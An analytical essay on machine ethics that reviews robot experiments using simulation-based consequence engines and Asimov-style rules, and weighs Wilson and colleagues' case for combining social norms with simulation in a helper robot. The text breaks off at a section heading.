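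The e-puck's computer was too weak to run the simulator, so a nearby laptop ran it. The simulator ran at about 600 times real time and restarted every half-second, which let it simulate 300 seconds in each cycle. The researchers chose to simulate each action for 10 seconds, so A could consider about 30 actions per cycle. Each action was to drive to one point on a six-by-five grid covering a square metre around the hole and A's goal.

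To score these points, the researchers gave A an attraction towards its goal and a stronger attraction towards any robot that the simulation predicted would be in danger. The engine then factored in the predicted danger to every robot.

In the first trial, A was alone, and the straight route to its goal led into the hole. A drove around the hole in every run.

In the second trial, H drove straight towards the hole. A set off for its goal, predicted that H would fall in, and turned to cut H off. H's collision avoidance then made it swerve away from the hole, and A went back to its route. A saved H every time, although Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs they did.

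The third trial added a second proxy human, H2. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs A saved neither proxy 14 times, one 16 times and both 3 times. It therefore saved at least one proxy in about 58% of runs and both in about 9%, which matches the percentages in the paper.

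### Why the robot dithered

The 14 failures are the most interesting result, because A had enough time to save one of the proxies. In the videos, A started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

Robot A dithered because its engine ran every half-second without storing the previous decision. Two robots in almost equal danger get almost equal scores, so a small change in any robot's position can reverse the ranking. Each turn might be justified by the current scores, but A could still achieve nothing.

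The successes depended a lot on chance. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one proxy before the other. When that happened, A went to save the first proxy, and the rest of the run resembled the second trial. In the three runs where A saved both, it finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the other proxy in time.

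Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought ethical considerations should determine such a rule, not engineering ones. This is a good reason not to let a programmer decide that a robot should save children before adults, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started". On almost any ethical view, saving one person at random is better than saving nobody.

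The lack of memory did have a benefit. The engine assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed, which was never exactly true, and each fresh start corrected the error. The predictions improved as A got closer. A robot could keep this benefit without dithering if it committed to saving H but continued to update its route.

### A humanoid robot that follows Asimov's laws

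The group then switched to NAO robots, which are humanoid and therefore better suited to studying how robots interact with people. Winfield (2015) explains in *Towards ethical robots* that Vanderelst had to rebuild the whole consequence engine for them. The new robot's controller had a separate ethical layer that checked proposed actions before the robot carried them out. Keeping this layer separate lets engineers examine it without understanding the rest of the controller.

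Vanderelst and Winfield wanted the robot to follow the three laws of robotics from Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The laws' clear order of priority made them convenient to test, though Vanderelst and Winfield gave them no special ethical status.

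One NAO had the ethical layer and another served as the proxy human. They moved around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two small tables, A and B, and the researchers could designate either table as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot did the following:

1. It guessed which table the proxy human was heading for by finding the one closest to the direction of the proxy's gaze.
2. It listed up to five places to go: the two tables and three evenly spaced points along the proxy's predicted path. It dropped any place it could not reach before the proxy did. If the proxy was standing still, it considered only the tables.
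3. It simulated going to each place and worked out where both robots would end up.
4. It scored the outcomes and, if one was clearly best, went to that place.

The simulation relied on the assumptions that the human walks to her goal in a straight line, is less safe the closer she is to the dangerous table, stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and prefers the robot to follow her orders.

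The robot calculated her safety from her predicted final distance d from the danger, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(d − t)))

Here t is the distance at which safety is one half, and b determines how sharply safety changes around that distance. Vanderelst and Winfield arbitrarily set t to 0.25 and b to 10, but report that other values gave similar results. The human's safety is 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at half a metre. The robot treats her as in danger if her safety is 0.75 or less, which happens when it predicts that she will end up within about 36 centimetres of the table. It calculates its own safety with the same formula.

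It then combines these numbers into one score for the desirability of each action. Let H be the human's safety and R the robot's. Let O be 1 if the action follows an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. The version of the formula that fits the four experiments is:

- If H is above 0.75, desirability = R + 0.75 × O.
- If H is 0.75 or below, desirability = H.

While the human is safe, the robot considers its orders and its own safety, and it gives the orders enough weight that it will go into danger to follow them. Once she is in danger, it considers only her safety. The 0.75 in the first line must be a weight on obedience. If the robot subtracted 0.75 from the total instead, it would follow its order in the fourth experiment and let the human walk into danger.

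The four experiments tested different parts of this ranking. The scores below follow from the formula if the robot's own safety is close to 1 when it is away from the danger.

| Experiment | Situation | Scores | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot starts out for the dangerous table, and the human stands still. | Safe table 1.00, dangerous table 0.08 | Went to the safe table |
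| 2. Obedience | As in 1, but the human orders the robot to the dangerous table. | Obey 0.83, disobey 0.25 | Went to the dangerous table |
| 3. Human safety | The human walks towards the dangerous table, and the robot starts out for the other one. | Carry on 0.08, intercept up to 1.00 | Stopped the human |
| 4. Safety against obedience | As in 3, but the human orders the robot to the other table. | Obey 0.08, intercept up to 0.25 | Stopped the human, then followed the order |

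The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require in all four experiments. In the third, it went closer to the danger than the human did. The 2016 version adds a comparison to the fourth experiment. When the table the human was walking towards was safe, the robot left her alone and went to the dangerous table as ordered. This suggests that it intervened because it predicted harm, not just because she was moving.

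On the reading above, the published description doesn't match the result of the fourth experiment. The ethical layer is supposed to step in only if the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that the robot doesn't switch between actions for trivial reasons. Intercepting the human in that experiment scores at most 0.17 higher, so the layer should have let the robot obey. Since the robot did intercept her, the program probably differed from the description in some detail.

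The margin could also cause trouble when two points on the human's path are equally good places to stop her. Neither beats the other by 0.2, so the robot would carry on with what it was doing while she walked into danger. The 2016 version of the layer compared the best action with the worst, which avoids this problem but would allow a robot to switch back and forth between two equally urgent rescues. It would be better to compare the best action with the one the robot is already carrying out. The robot would then abandon an errand to save somebody, but it wouldn't abandon one rescue for another that was only slightly more promising.

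Both robots were laboratory demonstrations. Winfield said in 2025 that no ethical robots existed in the real world and none seemed likely for some years. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, a later paper by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, aims for ethical reasoning that people can inspect and verify. The evaluation logic also needs protection, since Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) reports that a very simple change to it made a NAO robot aggressive towards its proxy human.

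### Simulating whether to help Oscar

Wilson and colleagues want a robot to simulate effects that are less visible than someone falling into a hole. In the ball-clearing example, Walter can do nothing, help Oscar without asking, or ask for permission to help. If it asks, Oscar may say yes, say no, or not respond. Walter asks again if it gets no response.

Wilson and colleagues call this a multi-trajectory simulation, because it branches both where Walter has a choice and where Oscar may respond in different ways. They label its six possible end states A to F. In A, Walter helps without asking, and the job takes the least time. In B, Walter helps after getting permission, which takes slightly longer. In F, Walter does nothing, and Oscar finishes alone.

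A is more efficient in a single run, though the difference may be small. To predict longer-term effects, Walter can simulate the same job repeatedly, starting each run from the end state of the last. If helping saves three minutes per job, for example, it saves five hours over a hundred jobs.

Walter can also predict trust by repeating the simulation. Suppose that Walter does nothing. Oscar ends the run with a slightly stronger expectation that Walter will keep to its own share, and the next run starts from that expectation and strengthens it further. Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that people come to trust a machine that repeatedly performs as expected, so after enough runs Walter can predict that Oscar will trust it not to overstep its instructions. They compare Walter to a dog so well trained that its owner can leave a steak within its reach.

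Any consistent behaviour can build trust in this way. Oscar will learn to count on Walter's help if it always helps without asking, or on being asked if it always asks first. If Walter only sometimes asks, the work takes almost as little time, but Oscar never learns what to expect.

Wilson and colleagues give no numbers for this, but a simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose Oscar's expectation that Walter will help without asking starts at 0.5, and each job closes a fifth of the gap between that expectation and what Walter does. If Walter helps without asking ten times in a row, the expectation rises to about 0.95. If Walter alternates between asking and not asking, the expectation soon settles into swinging between 0.44 and 0.56, which is too close to even odds to help Oscar predict what Walter will do.

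The result depends on what the designers assume about how Oscar learns. They would have built into the model the idea that consistency creates trust, so Walter would not discover this itself. If Oscar instead grew more resentful each time a robot stood idle and watched him work, the same procedure would still predict growing trust unless the model also included resentment. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may affect Oscar's attitude to Walter as a co-worker.

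### When the other team arrives

Wilson and colleagues also add an outside event to the simulation, the arrival of the team that has booked the field. If Walter helps, the field is clear on time, and if it does nothing, the work finishes late. The other team may also arrive on time or late. There are five cases in total, because when both the work and the team are late, it also matters which is later.

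| Case | What happens | The other team | Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Walter helps, and the team arrives on time | Appreciates that the field is ready | Glad to finish in time, but a little sad not to have done his whole share |
| 1B | Walter helps, and the team arrives late | Appreciative or indifferent | Thinks the help was unnecessary and regrets it |
| 2A | Walter does nothing, and the team arrives on time | Annoyed that the field isn't ready | Embarrassed and guilty |
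| 2Bi | Walter does nothing, and the team arrives late, after Oscar has finished | No reaction | Proud, and grateful that Walter let him finish |
| 2Bii | Walter does nothing, and the team arrives late, before Oscar has finished | Greatly annoyed | Guilty, and sorry that he got no help |

Walter can see from the cases what it is risking. Helping never annoys the other team, and at worst it leaves Oscar with some regret. Doing nothing can lead to Oscar's happiest outcome, in 2Bi, but also to the two cases in which everybody is unhappy.

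But to decide what to do, Walter would also need to know how likely each case is and how to compare Oscar's pride with the other team's annoyance. Wilson and colleagues assign no probabilities to the cases. They say that a simulation can make the choice obvious if only one action has a good outcome, but that some other mechanism must decide when every action has a mixture of good and bad outcomes.

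The simulation can still correct a prediction that stops too early. A robot that considered only the state of the field would treat 1A and 1B as equally good, since the work finishes on time in both. Including Oscar in the simulation lets the robot recognize that its help was welcome in one case and unnecessary in the other.

### Too many futures and no last one

In theory, a robot could simulate every possible action, every action that might follow, and all their effects on everyone. Wilson and colleagues consider this infeasible because there are too many possible states and because ordinary life, unlike chess, has no well-defined end.

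The e-puck experiment illustrates the first problem. Robot A could simulate 30 actions every half-second. If it also considered 30 possible second actions after each first one, it would have to compare 900 sequences, which would take about 15 seconds at the same speed. By then H could have travelled about a metre and fallen into the hole. With a third action, there would be 27,000 sequences, and A would need nearly eight minutes. A computer 30 times as fast would let A look only one action further ahead in the same time.

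This calculation leaves out what other people might do. If Oscar could respond in three ways to each of Walter's actions, every step would multiply the number of futures by another three.

A robot can save time by considering fewer candidates. The NAO considered at most five places to go, and Vanderelst and Winfield think a small number should usually be enough. They cite a model of human reasoning that fitted people's behaviour best when it limited them to comparing two or three strategies. But people may manage with so few because they are good at thinking of the right ones. The NAO had good candidates because its designers knew it might have to block someone's path. Norms could also help narrow the list.

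The second problem is deciding how far ahead to look. The e-puck looked 10 seconds ahead because that suited its available computing power. It couldn't predict a danger 11 seconds away until the next half-second or so, but that still left it time to avoid a hole. The same approach would fail for a slow effect such as resentment, because every 10-second prediction could look harmless while the relationship steadily got worse.

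If Walter's simulation stopped when the field was clear, it could miss Oscar's embarrassment, which might begin only when the players arrive, and his trust, which would take many jobs to develop. Simulating a year ahead would cover these effects, but small errors could add up, and unlike the e-puck, Walter would get few chances to correct them. So the designer has to choose a stopping point, and that choice can change which action looks best. Helping looks best if the simulation ends with the job, but running it for another month may make asking look best instead.

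### Predicting people

The experiments provide little evidence about whether a robot can predict real people, because the proxy humans were unusually predictable. In Vanderelst and Winfield's model, the human would stop if the robot came within half a metre. The researchers had programmed the proxy human to do exactly this. A real person might walk around the robot, push past it, or stop and then carry on once it had left.

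The proxy also walked very slowly, at no more than 3 centimetres per second, compared with 8 for the robot that had to catch it. An adult usually walks at more than a metre per second, so a NAO moving at 8 centimetres per second would rarely get in front of anyone in time.

The researchers also had each robot turn its head towards its goal, and the ethical robot used the proxy's head direction to work out where it was going. But Winfield introduces simulation-based reasoning with the example of a person who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement because they aren't looking where they are going. A robot that relied on that person's gaze could easily predict the wrong path, and people who need rescuing may often be distracted.

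Better tracking could improve predictions of movement, since the robot can compare them with the person's position a moment later. The e-puck's crude assumption that H would travel in a straight line worked because A could correct it twice a second. Predictions about feelings are much harder to correct. Oscar may not show that he feels slighted, and may tell nobody until he asks for a different partner months later. By then, Walter could have made the same wrong prediction on every job without any sign of the error.

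A more detailed model of Oscar would take a lot of computation. Roth (2024), in *Robust, Efficient, Dynamic Theory of Mind*, points out that the number of possible theories about another person's mind can be vast, and that detailed computer simulations of how people reason about what others think and feel take a long time to run. People take shortcuts, such as relying on stereotypes or assuming that others see things as they do. A robot could save time with similar shortcuts, but it would risk similar mistakes, such as assuming that Oscar resents help because the last person it worked with did.

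## Why does neither method meet all three criteria alone?

Wilson and colleagues think that norms and simulation fail in different places, so each can make up for what the other lacks. They don't set this out as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. A robot that works with people for a long time must do well on efficiency, solidarity and prosocial concern. Doing well on one doesn't excuse failing another.
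2. The criteria can conflict, so the robot cannot satisfy all of them by pursuing one.
3. Norms protect dignity and trust cheaply, but a robot that only follows norms cannot tell when a norm has stopped serving its purpose or is blocking urgent work.
4. Simulation can represent all three criteria, but it costs too much to run in full, and it doesn't settle which mixed outcome the robot should prefer.
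5. Norms can supply the preference that simulation lacks, and simulation can reveal consequences that norms leave out.

If all five premises are true, the robot needs both methods. The first is reasonable for a robot that shares a field with Oscar, though it would be doubtful for one that works alone in a warehouse. The dispute over Oscar's orange ball illustrates the second. The other three need more support.

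### What norms save and what they leave out

Walter only has to check the five conditions of the permission norm to determine that it should ask Oscar before picking up an orange ball. Oscar keeps control of his share of the work, and Walter doesn't need a concept of pride or dignity.

Following norms takes little computation because other people have already found out what tends to go well. Wilson and colleagues suggest that norms may implicitly contain the long-term benefits of cooperation. Someone who holds a door for a stranger may get nothing in return, but life is easier where people hold doors. Wilson and colleagues expect norms to work best where disrespect is especially harmful, or where etiquette is part of the job, as in a vocation with strong traditions.

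The drawback is that a robot can store a norm without storing the reasons for it. Wilson and colleagues mention a toxic spill that a team must clean up quickly. Suppose Walter and Oscar are the team, and a puddle on Oscar's side is running towards a drain. If the permission norm applies, Walter stops to ask. On the football field, asking would take a few seconds and spare Oscar's feelings, but here the delay could let the chemical reach a river. Wilson and colleagues think a team should re-examine the situation when looking after the relationship gets in the way of safety or health.

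The paper's own norms would make the problem worse. Walter may help without asking only if it is Oscar's subordinate and the expected harm from failure is low. A dangerous spill doesn't meet the second condition, so Walter is most likely to stop and ask when there is least time to do so. The permission norm reflects one of its purposes by applying only when more trust is desirable, but it gives Walter no way to weigh Oscar's trust against the harm of a poisoned river.

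### What simulation adds and what it leaves open

With simulation, Walter could at least estimate both sides of that comparison. It might predict that the puddle will reach the drain in 20 seconds, that asking will take 10 seconds, and that Oscar will be slightly annoyed if it doesn't ask. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work on simulating physical systems, teammates' decisions and moral decisions, and match these to efficiency, solidarity and prosocial concern. The examples come from separate projects, so they suggest that each kind of simulation is feasible, but not that one robot could do all three at once.

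Simulating every possible future would take too long, but checking each action separately can miss bad combinations. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer can quickly take every ingredient that tastes good by itself, but could end up with ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of finding the best salad, the customer would have to consider every combination, which would take about 34 years for 30 ingredients at one combination per second.

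A robot's actions combine in a similar way. Asking Oscar for permission and helping him are each fine alone, but asking and then helping after he has said no is worse than either. A robot that checks each action separately can miss this, while one that simulates every sequence may not finish before the players arrive.

After running the simulation, Walter must still choose between protecting Oscar's pride and sparing the other team annoyance. Wilson and colleagues suggest applying norms at this point. If the appropriate norm is to avoid irritating the other team, Walter should help. If it is to keep Oscar's morale up, Walter should let him finish, because that offers the chance of the best result for Oscar. These two norms reproduce the conflict between prosocial concern and solidarity that Walter started with. Norms settle the choice only if Walter knows which one matters more, so the fifth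 premise also needs a ranking of the norms.

The following table summarises this assessment and Wilson and colleagues' view of choosing by utility. The entries rest on their reasoning about examples, not on measurements.

| Method | Efficiency | Solidarity | Prosocial concern | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Quick to apply, but can hold up urgent work | Good where respect and etiquette matter | Good where the robot knows the local customs | A way to notice that a norm has stopped serving its purpose |
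| Simulation | Can identify the fastest plan, but takes time itself | Can include trust and resentment, if the model of the partner is good | Can include bystanders and people who arrive later | Time to run it fully, and a ranking of mixed outcomes |
| Utility maximisation | Good | Depends on the number for it | Depends on the number for it | A principled way to set the numbers |

### In principle, or under real limits?

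Wilson and colleagues say that a hybrid "will ultimately be necessary". This could mean that no robot could meet all three criteria with one method, however fast and well informed it was, or, more weakly, that no robot with limited time and knowledge could do so.

The strong claim is false for norms. A robot with a list that pairs every possible situation with the best action would always act well and would never need to simulate anything. Nobody could write this list, but only because nobody has enough knowledge or time.

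For simulation, the strong claim is true, but it doesn't show that a robot needs social norms. Simulation predicts outcomes without choosing between them, so even a robot with a perfect simulator would need some way to rank them. This could be a utility function or a simple order of priorities.

The strong claim does not follow from the definition of prosocial concern, even though that definition includes respect for social norms. If respect means behaving as the norms require, a perfect simulator could manage it by predicting who would object to what. If respect means acting because of the norm, the robot needs norms by definition, and we learn nothing about the limits of simulation.

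Wilson and colleagues' reasons mostly support the weaker claim. They call exhaustive simulation computationally infeasible, worry about the time and energy it would use in real situations, and doubt that designers can find utilities that suit every scenario. These reasons all concern the practical limits of robots and their designers.

Stenseke also supports the weaker claim, but he finds such limits almost everywhere. He examined problems from outcome-based, rule-based and virtue-based ethics and found that most are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them exactly grows very rapidly with their size. Some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

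Adding norms does not necessarily make simulation tractable. Matching a few stored conditions is fast, but working out everything that follows from a large set of general rules may not be. If both methods are intractable when done perfectly, a hybrid can only gain by using a rough version of each, such as a few norms to rule out most of the options and a short simulation to check the rest. Stenseke includes the benefits of such hybrids among his findings.

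The weaker claim also depends on the robot's job. A robot that clears trays in one cafeteria might do well enough with norms alone, because its designers can anticipate most of what happens there. The case for a hybrid gets stronger as the robot meets more situations that nobody planned for.

### One utility function for everything

The strongest alternative to a hybrid is a robot that simulates outcomes and ranks them with a single utility function covering all three criteria. The utility function would provide the ranking that simulation alone lacks, without any norms.

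Suppose that Walter scores its options from −1 to 1, and that the players are about to arrive. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Option | Efficiency | Solidarity | Prosocial concern | Total with equal weights | Total with solidarity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, helping scores 1 point higher than waiting. If solidarity counts double, waiting scores 1 point higher. The two options tie when solidarity has a weight of 1.5, so Walter's behaviour depends on whether a designer sets the weight slightly above or below that.

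Wilson and colleagues object to this. They agree that utility suits efficiency, because a planner can search for the fastest way to clear the field. But they see no clear way to weigh Oscar's dignity against the other team's time. They also point to the footbridge case, in which someone could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing one man in front of it. A utility function that counted only lives would favour pushing him, but most people think this is impermissible. In a related case, people's judgments also vary with whether the person sacrificed is a child or a relative.

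A designer can usually adjust the utilities until they match what people say. Wilson and Scheutz did this in 2015, changing utilities to reflect empathy and prosocial concern. With Arnold, they now call such utility assignments "often fairly arbitrary" and admit that their earlier model had no systematic values for acting with empathy or for helping someone feel competent.

A utility function can represent human judgments if they consistently rank a finite list of outcomes, because a designer can assign 1 to the worst outcome, 2 to the next and so on. If people object to pushing, "Walter pushed someone" can be part of the outcome. The complaint about utility must therefore be that the numbers come after the judgments and don't help anyone reach them. This is a good objection to using a utility function as a source of moral guidance, but a weaker one to using it to store guidance from elsewhere.

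Wilson and colleagues also overstate how much the weights would have to change between situations. They argue that speed may matter most in one case and dignity in another, so no fixed utilities could suit both. But often only the scores need to change. If the players aren't due for an hour, neither option affects them, so both score 0 for prosocial concern. With the same equal weights, helping then scores 0 and waiting scores 1, so Walter now leaves Oscar to finish, which is sensible.

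A better list of options can matter more than the weights. Suppose Walter can also ask Oscar first, Oscar will probably agree, and asking scores 1 for efficiency, 0 for solidarity and 1 for prosocial concern. Asking beats both other options whether solidarity counts once or twice. Walter needs precise weights only when every option sacrifices something important.

Norms also require arbitrary numbers. The subordinate norm includes a limit on how bad a failure may be, but Wilson and colleagues don't explain how to set it. Any robot that resolves conflicts by the strength of its norms also needs numbers for those strengths.

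### Ways to avoid arbitrary weights

Walter could learn the weights from people through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how someone behaves and infers what they value. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others have suggested using it to give machines human values. If Oscar regularly turned down help that would have saved him time, Walter could infer that he cares about finishing his own share, and the designer would no longer have to guess the weight on solidarity.

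Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that this method isn't enough for an ethical robot. Two of them had also worked on Relational Enhancement, so they are defending a position related to their own work. In one of their examples, a simulated shop sells a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket gains the agent 30, while stealing it gains, on average, 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught. Stealing is therefore the better choice for the agent whenever that probability is below 30%, and a machine that learned its values from such an agent would learn to shoplift.

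A robot that learned norms by watching people would also have trouble if those people behaved badly. But people can state a norm against stealing even in a shop where everyone steals, and a robot that stores norms explicitly can learn the norm from that statement.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the norm behind it. One person may respond to somebody in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand. These look like different preferences, but both people may be following the same norm of attending to someone who is suffering. A robot should also be able to say why it is standing in a queue, or explain how queues work, if someone asks. A system that has only learned to reproduce behaviour has no stored reason to give, and nobody can easily find and correct the source of an error. They conclude that robots must represent legal,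 ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions.

This is more convincing for a large learned system than for Walter's three weights, which Oscar could read and change. But prosocial concern is about people outside the team, and if Walter learns from Oscar's choices, it learns only how much Oscar cares about them. If Oscar never minds keeping other teams waiting, Walter will learn to give their waiting no weight. Somebody has to decide whose choices Walter should learn from, because inverse reinforcement learning doesn't decide that.

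Ranking the objectives would avoid weights. Walter could consider prosocial concern first and use the other criteria only to break ties. In the example above, Walter would then help Oscar, but it would wait if solidarity came first. The designer would still have to choose the order, and a ranking is more extreme than weights. With prosocial concern strictly first, sparing the players ten seconds would justify any amount of humiliation for Oscar. A designer could add a threshold below which a delay doesn't count, but would have to choose that number too.

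The NAO robot that followed Asimov's laws already had such a ranking in its formula. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield describes its ethics as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results. But he adds that hard-coded harm-minimisation rules compel its decisions. So the best-known demonstration of simulation also relies on rules.

The same boundary is unclear in surveys of the field. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) introduces Asimov's three laws as a "consequential framework", although they are rules. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) classes one project as mainly consequentialist because its designers used rules but implemented them in a consequentialist way. If the methods overlap this much in practice, arguing for combining them partly means arguing that designers should do openly what some already do.

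### Arkin's governor

A third way to improve on plain utility is to add hard constraints that rule out some actions, however high their utility. Wilson and colleagues note that a constraint against physically pushing people would deal with the footbridge dilemma.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a system of this kind for armed military robots. His "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits, sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor does the following:

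1. It collects facts about the target and its surroundings, such as whether a hospital is nearby.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether at least one rule of the mission requires the attack. If none does, the governor blocks it.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a way to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best option would cause too much damage for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.

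Arkin's group tested this on a simulated drone, using invented figures for its weapons. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the prohibition on attacking cultural property stopped it from firing. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected positions that would have damaged the buildings and chose one that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi.

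The constraints protected the hospital absolutely, but none protected the people in the taxi in this way, so the governor treated their deaths as a quantity to minimise. Constraints reduce the number of decisions that depend on weights, but the remaining decisions can still determine whether people live or die.

In Wilson and colleagues' description of this approach, when every option breaks some rule, the robot prefers the one with the greatest utility and the fewest violations. They object that resolving conflicts between rules still requires utilities, which is fair, although a robot with a few well-chosen rules may not face such conflicts often. They also object that the approach misses the long-term effects of actions, which may matter most for solidarity and prosocial concern. This is true of a governor that only estimates the damage from the next attack, but a designer could give it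 a longer simulation.

Hard constraints can also protect relationships. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could apply to service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" version for health care to help manage relationships such as that between a patient and a caregiver. But if Walter had an absolute constraint against taking over Oscar's work without asking, it would stop to ask while the spill ran into the drain.

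A governor's prohibitions and obligations are explicit norms, and it predicts damage before it chooses. It therefore does little to show that utility is enough alone, since adding hard constraints to a utility-based method makes it a hybrid.

### Norms with the exceptions written in

A norm that told the robot to ask before taking over a partner's work, except in a chemical emergency, would handle the spill. A competent safety officer would probably write that exception before the robot started the job, and Walter could recognise the emergency from an alarm without simulating anything. The spill therefore shows that a norm can be badly written, but Wilson and colleagues need to show that norms alone cannot meet all three criteria.

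The argument is stronger when nobody has foreseen the exception. A robot that can distinguish only 20 yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether there is an alarm or a child present, has 1,048,576 possible combinations to deal with. Most features don't matter to most norms, so most of these combinations don't need their own exception. But the people writing the norms have to know in advance which ones do, and a robot in an ordinary street will eventually meet one they missed.

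The designer could instead write a general exception, such as "unless asking would lead to serious harm". This covers chemical spills, runaway prams and many other cases that nobody thought of. But in an unfamiliar situation, Walter has to predict whether asking would lead to serious harm, which requires at least a little simulation.

Norms alone may therefore be enough where exceptions are few and easy to recognize. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between a norm that misses some exceptions and one whose conditions refer to consequences.

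### The counterexamples and the conclusion

Wilson and colleagues concede that the strengths of the two methods could be reversed in some cases. A mental model might handle social roles and violations better than norms do, and keeping to norms might be more adaptive and do more for trust than using a mental model.

They don't give examples, but a norm may, for instance, require Walter to address Oscar formally because Oscar is its supervisor, even though Oscar finds this ridiculous and has started avoiding Walter. A robot with a good model of Oscar could notice this and stop addressing him formally.

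Conversely, suppose Walter simulates Oscar's mood every day, helping without asking when Oscar seems tired and standing back when he seems proud. Each decision might be best for that day, but a norm of always asking would be more consistent and could earn more trust.

These concessions weaken the third and fourth premises. If norms are only usually better for trust, and simulation is only usually better at detecting when a norm has gone wrong, a robot with both methods also needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Having both could help it catch an error, but could also lead it to override the right answer with the wrong one. Designers can combine the methods in several ways, and experiments are needed to determine whether any of them improves on a single method.

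Wilson and colleagues seem unsure how strong their conclusion is. They call a hybrid necessary at the start of the paper, but in the discussion they say only that both approaches are "worth keeping in mind". By the end, they call a hybrid only the "most promising" option.

Their argument also does not show that this final hybrid should contain only utility and social norms. They had just criticised adding ethical rules to utility because this misses long-term effects, and had offered simulation as the remedy. Without simulation, the hybrid looks a lot like Arkin's governor and is open to the same criticism. They may have meant "utility" to include simulated outcomes, but they had presented utility and simulation as separate approaches.

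Their premises better support a robot that has norms, some ability to predict and a way to rank the outcomes it predicts. The ranking could be a utility function or an order of priority among the norms.

### Gallagher's objection

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher would question whether a robot needs to predict Oscar's hidden feelings. He criticises both sides of a debate in psychology about how people understand each other. According to "theory theory", people apply general rules about how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's position and see what they would think or decide. In *Understanding Others*, Gallagher (2008) argues that people usually do neither.

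Both theories assume that other minds are hidden and that we work out what is going on in them by observing people from the outside. Gallagher thinks this describes psychology experiments better than ordinary life. In a well-known test, a child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Three-year-olds tend to answer wrongly that she will look in the box, which many psychologists take as evidence that they don't yet understand false beliefs. Gallagher points out that while these children only observe Sally, they interact with the experimenter and tend to have no trouble understanding what the experimenter wants from them.

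Gallagher argues that most understanding comes from perceiving and responding to people in a shared situation. If someone reaches for a set of keys near a locked door, we can learn as much about their intention from the door and the keys as from guessing what they are thinking. Infants can follow another person's eyes at nine months. At 18 months, a child who sees an adult struggling with a toy will pick it up and show the adult how it works. Adults can also rely on scripts, roles and cultural norms, so they can walk into a grocery store and immediately see who the cashier is. Gallagher accepts that behaviour is often ambiguous and that people sometimes conceal what they feel, but he thinks we need more elaborate reasoning only in the rare cases that puzzle us.

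On this view, Walter should model Oscar less and watch him more. Oscar might wave Walter over, point at the ball or hurry to get there first. If his behaviour is unclear, Walter can take a step towards the ball and see how Oscar reacts. This would take much less computation than simulating Oscar's pride, and Walter could correct a mistake immediately.

The blog post *Simulation Theory and Robotics* reports an opposite view, held by Robert Gordon, who originated simulation theory. He thought the theory was probably the dominant architecture for designing social robots. But he was describing the success of his own theory, and engineers can favor a design even if people don't understand each other that way.

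Gallagher's objection is stronger against simulation than against norms, because he gives norms and established practices an important part in ordinary understanding. The "theory" he rejects consists of rules for explaining behaviour, which are different from norms about what one ought to do. His argument is also about humans, who have practised interacting with other people since birth. A robot with a poor camera and no such practice might need to calculate what a person would see directly, as SONAR's trouble with following people's gaze suggests.

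Understanding Oscar is also only part of Walter's decision. Walter may see that Oscar is proud of his work and still not know whether to help him. The players who have booked the field are not there yet, so Walter cannot read their faces or respond to their gestures. To take them into account, it has to rely on a norm about bookings or predict what they will find when they arrive.

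## In what ways can norms and simulation be joined?

A designer who combines norms and simulation in one robot has to decide when each one runs and which takes precedence when they conflict. Wilson and colleagues suggest only one order, in which the robot simulates first and then applies norms to the results. At least four other arrangements are possible, and a robot can use several of them at once.

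| Arrangement | What the robot does | When it pays for simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms as a filter | Removes forbidden actions, then simulates the rest and takes the best | At every decision, for fewer actions |
| Norms as a judge | Simulates every action, then uses norms to choose between the predicted outcomes | At every decision, in full |
| Norms by default | Follows its norms, and simulates only if they conflict or the case is unusual | Occasionally |
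| Simulation as a source of norms | Simulates life under different norms and stores the best one | In advance |
| Norms in the model of other people | Assumes in its simulations that people will mostly follow their norms | At every decision, with fewer human responses to consider |

### Norms as a filter

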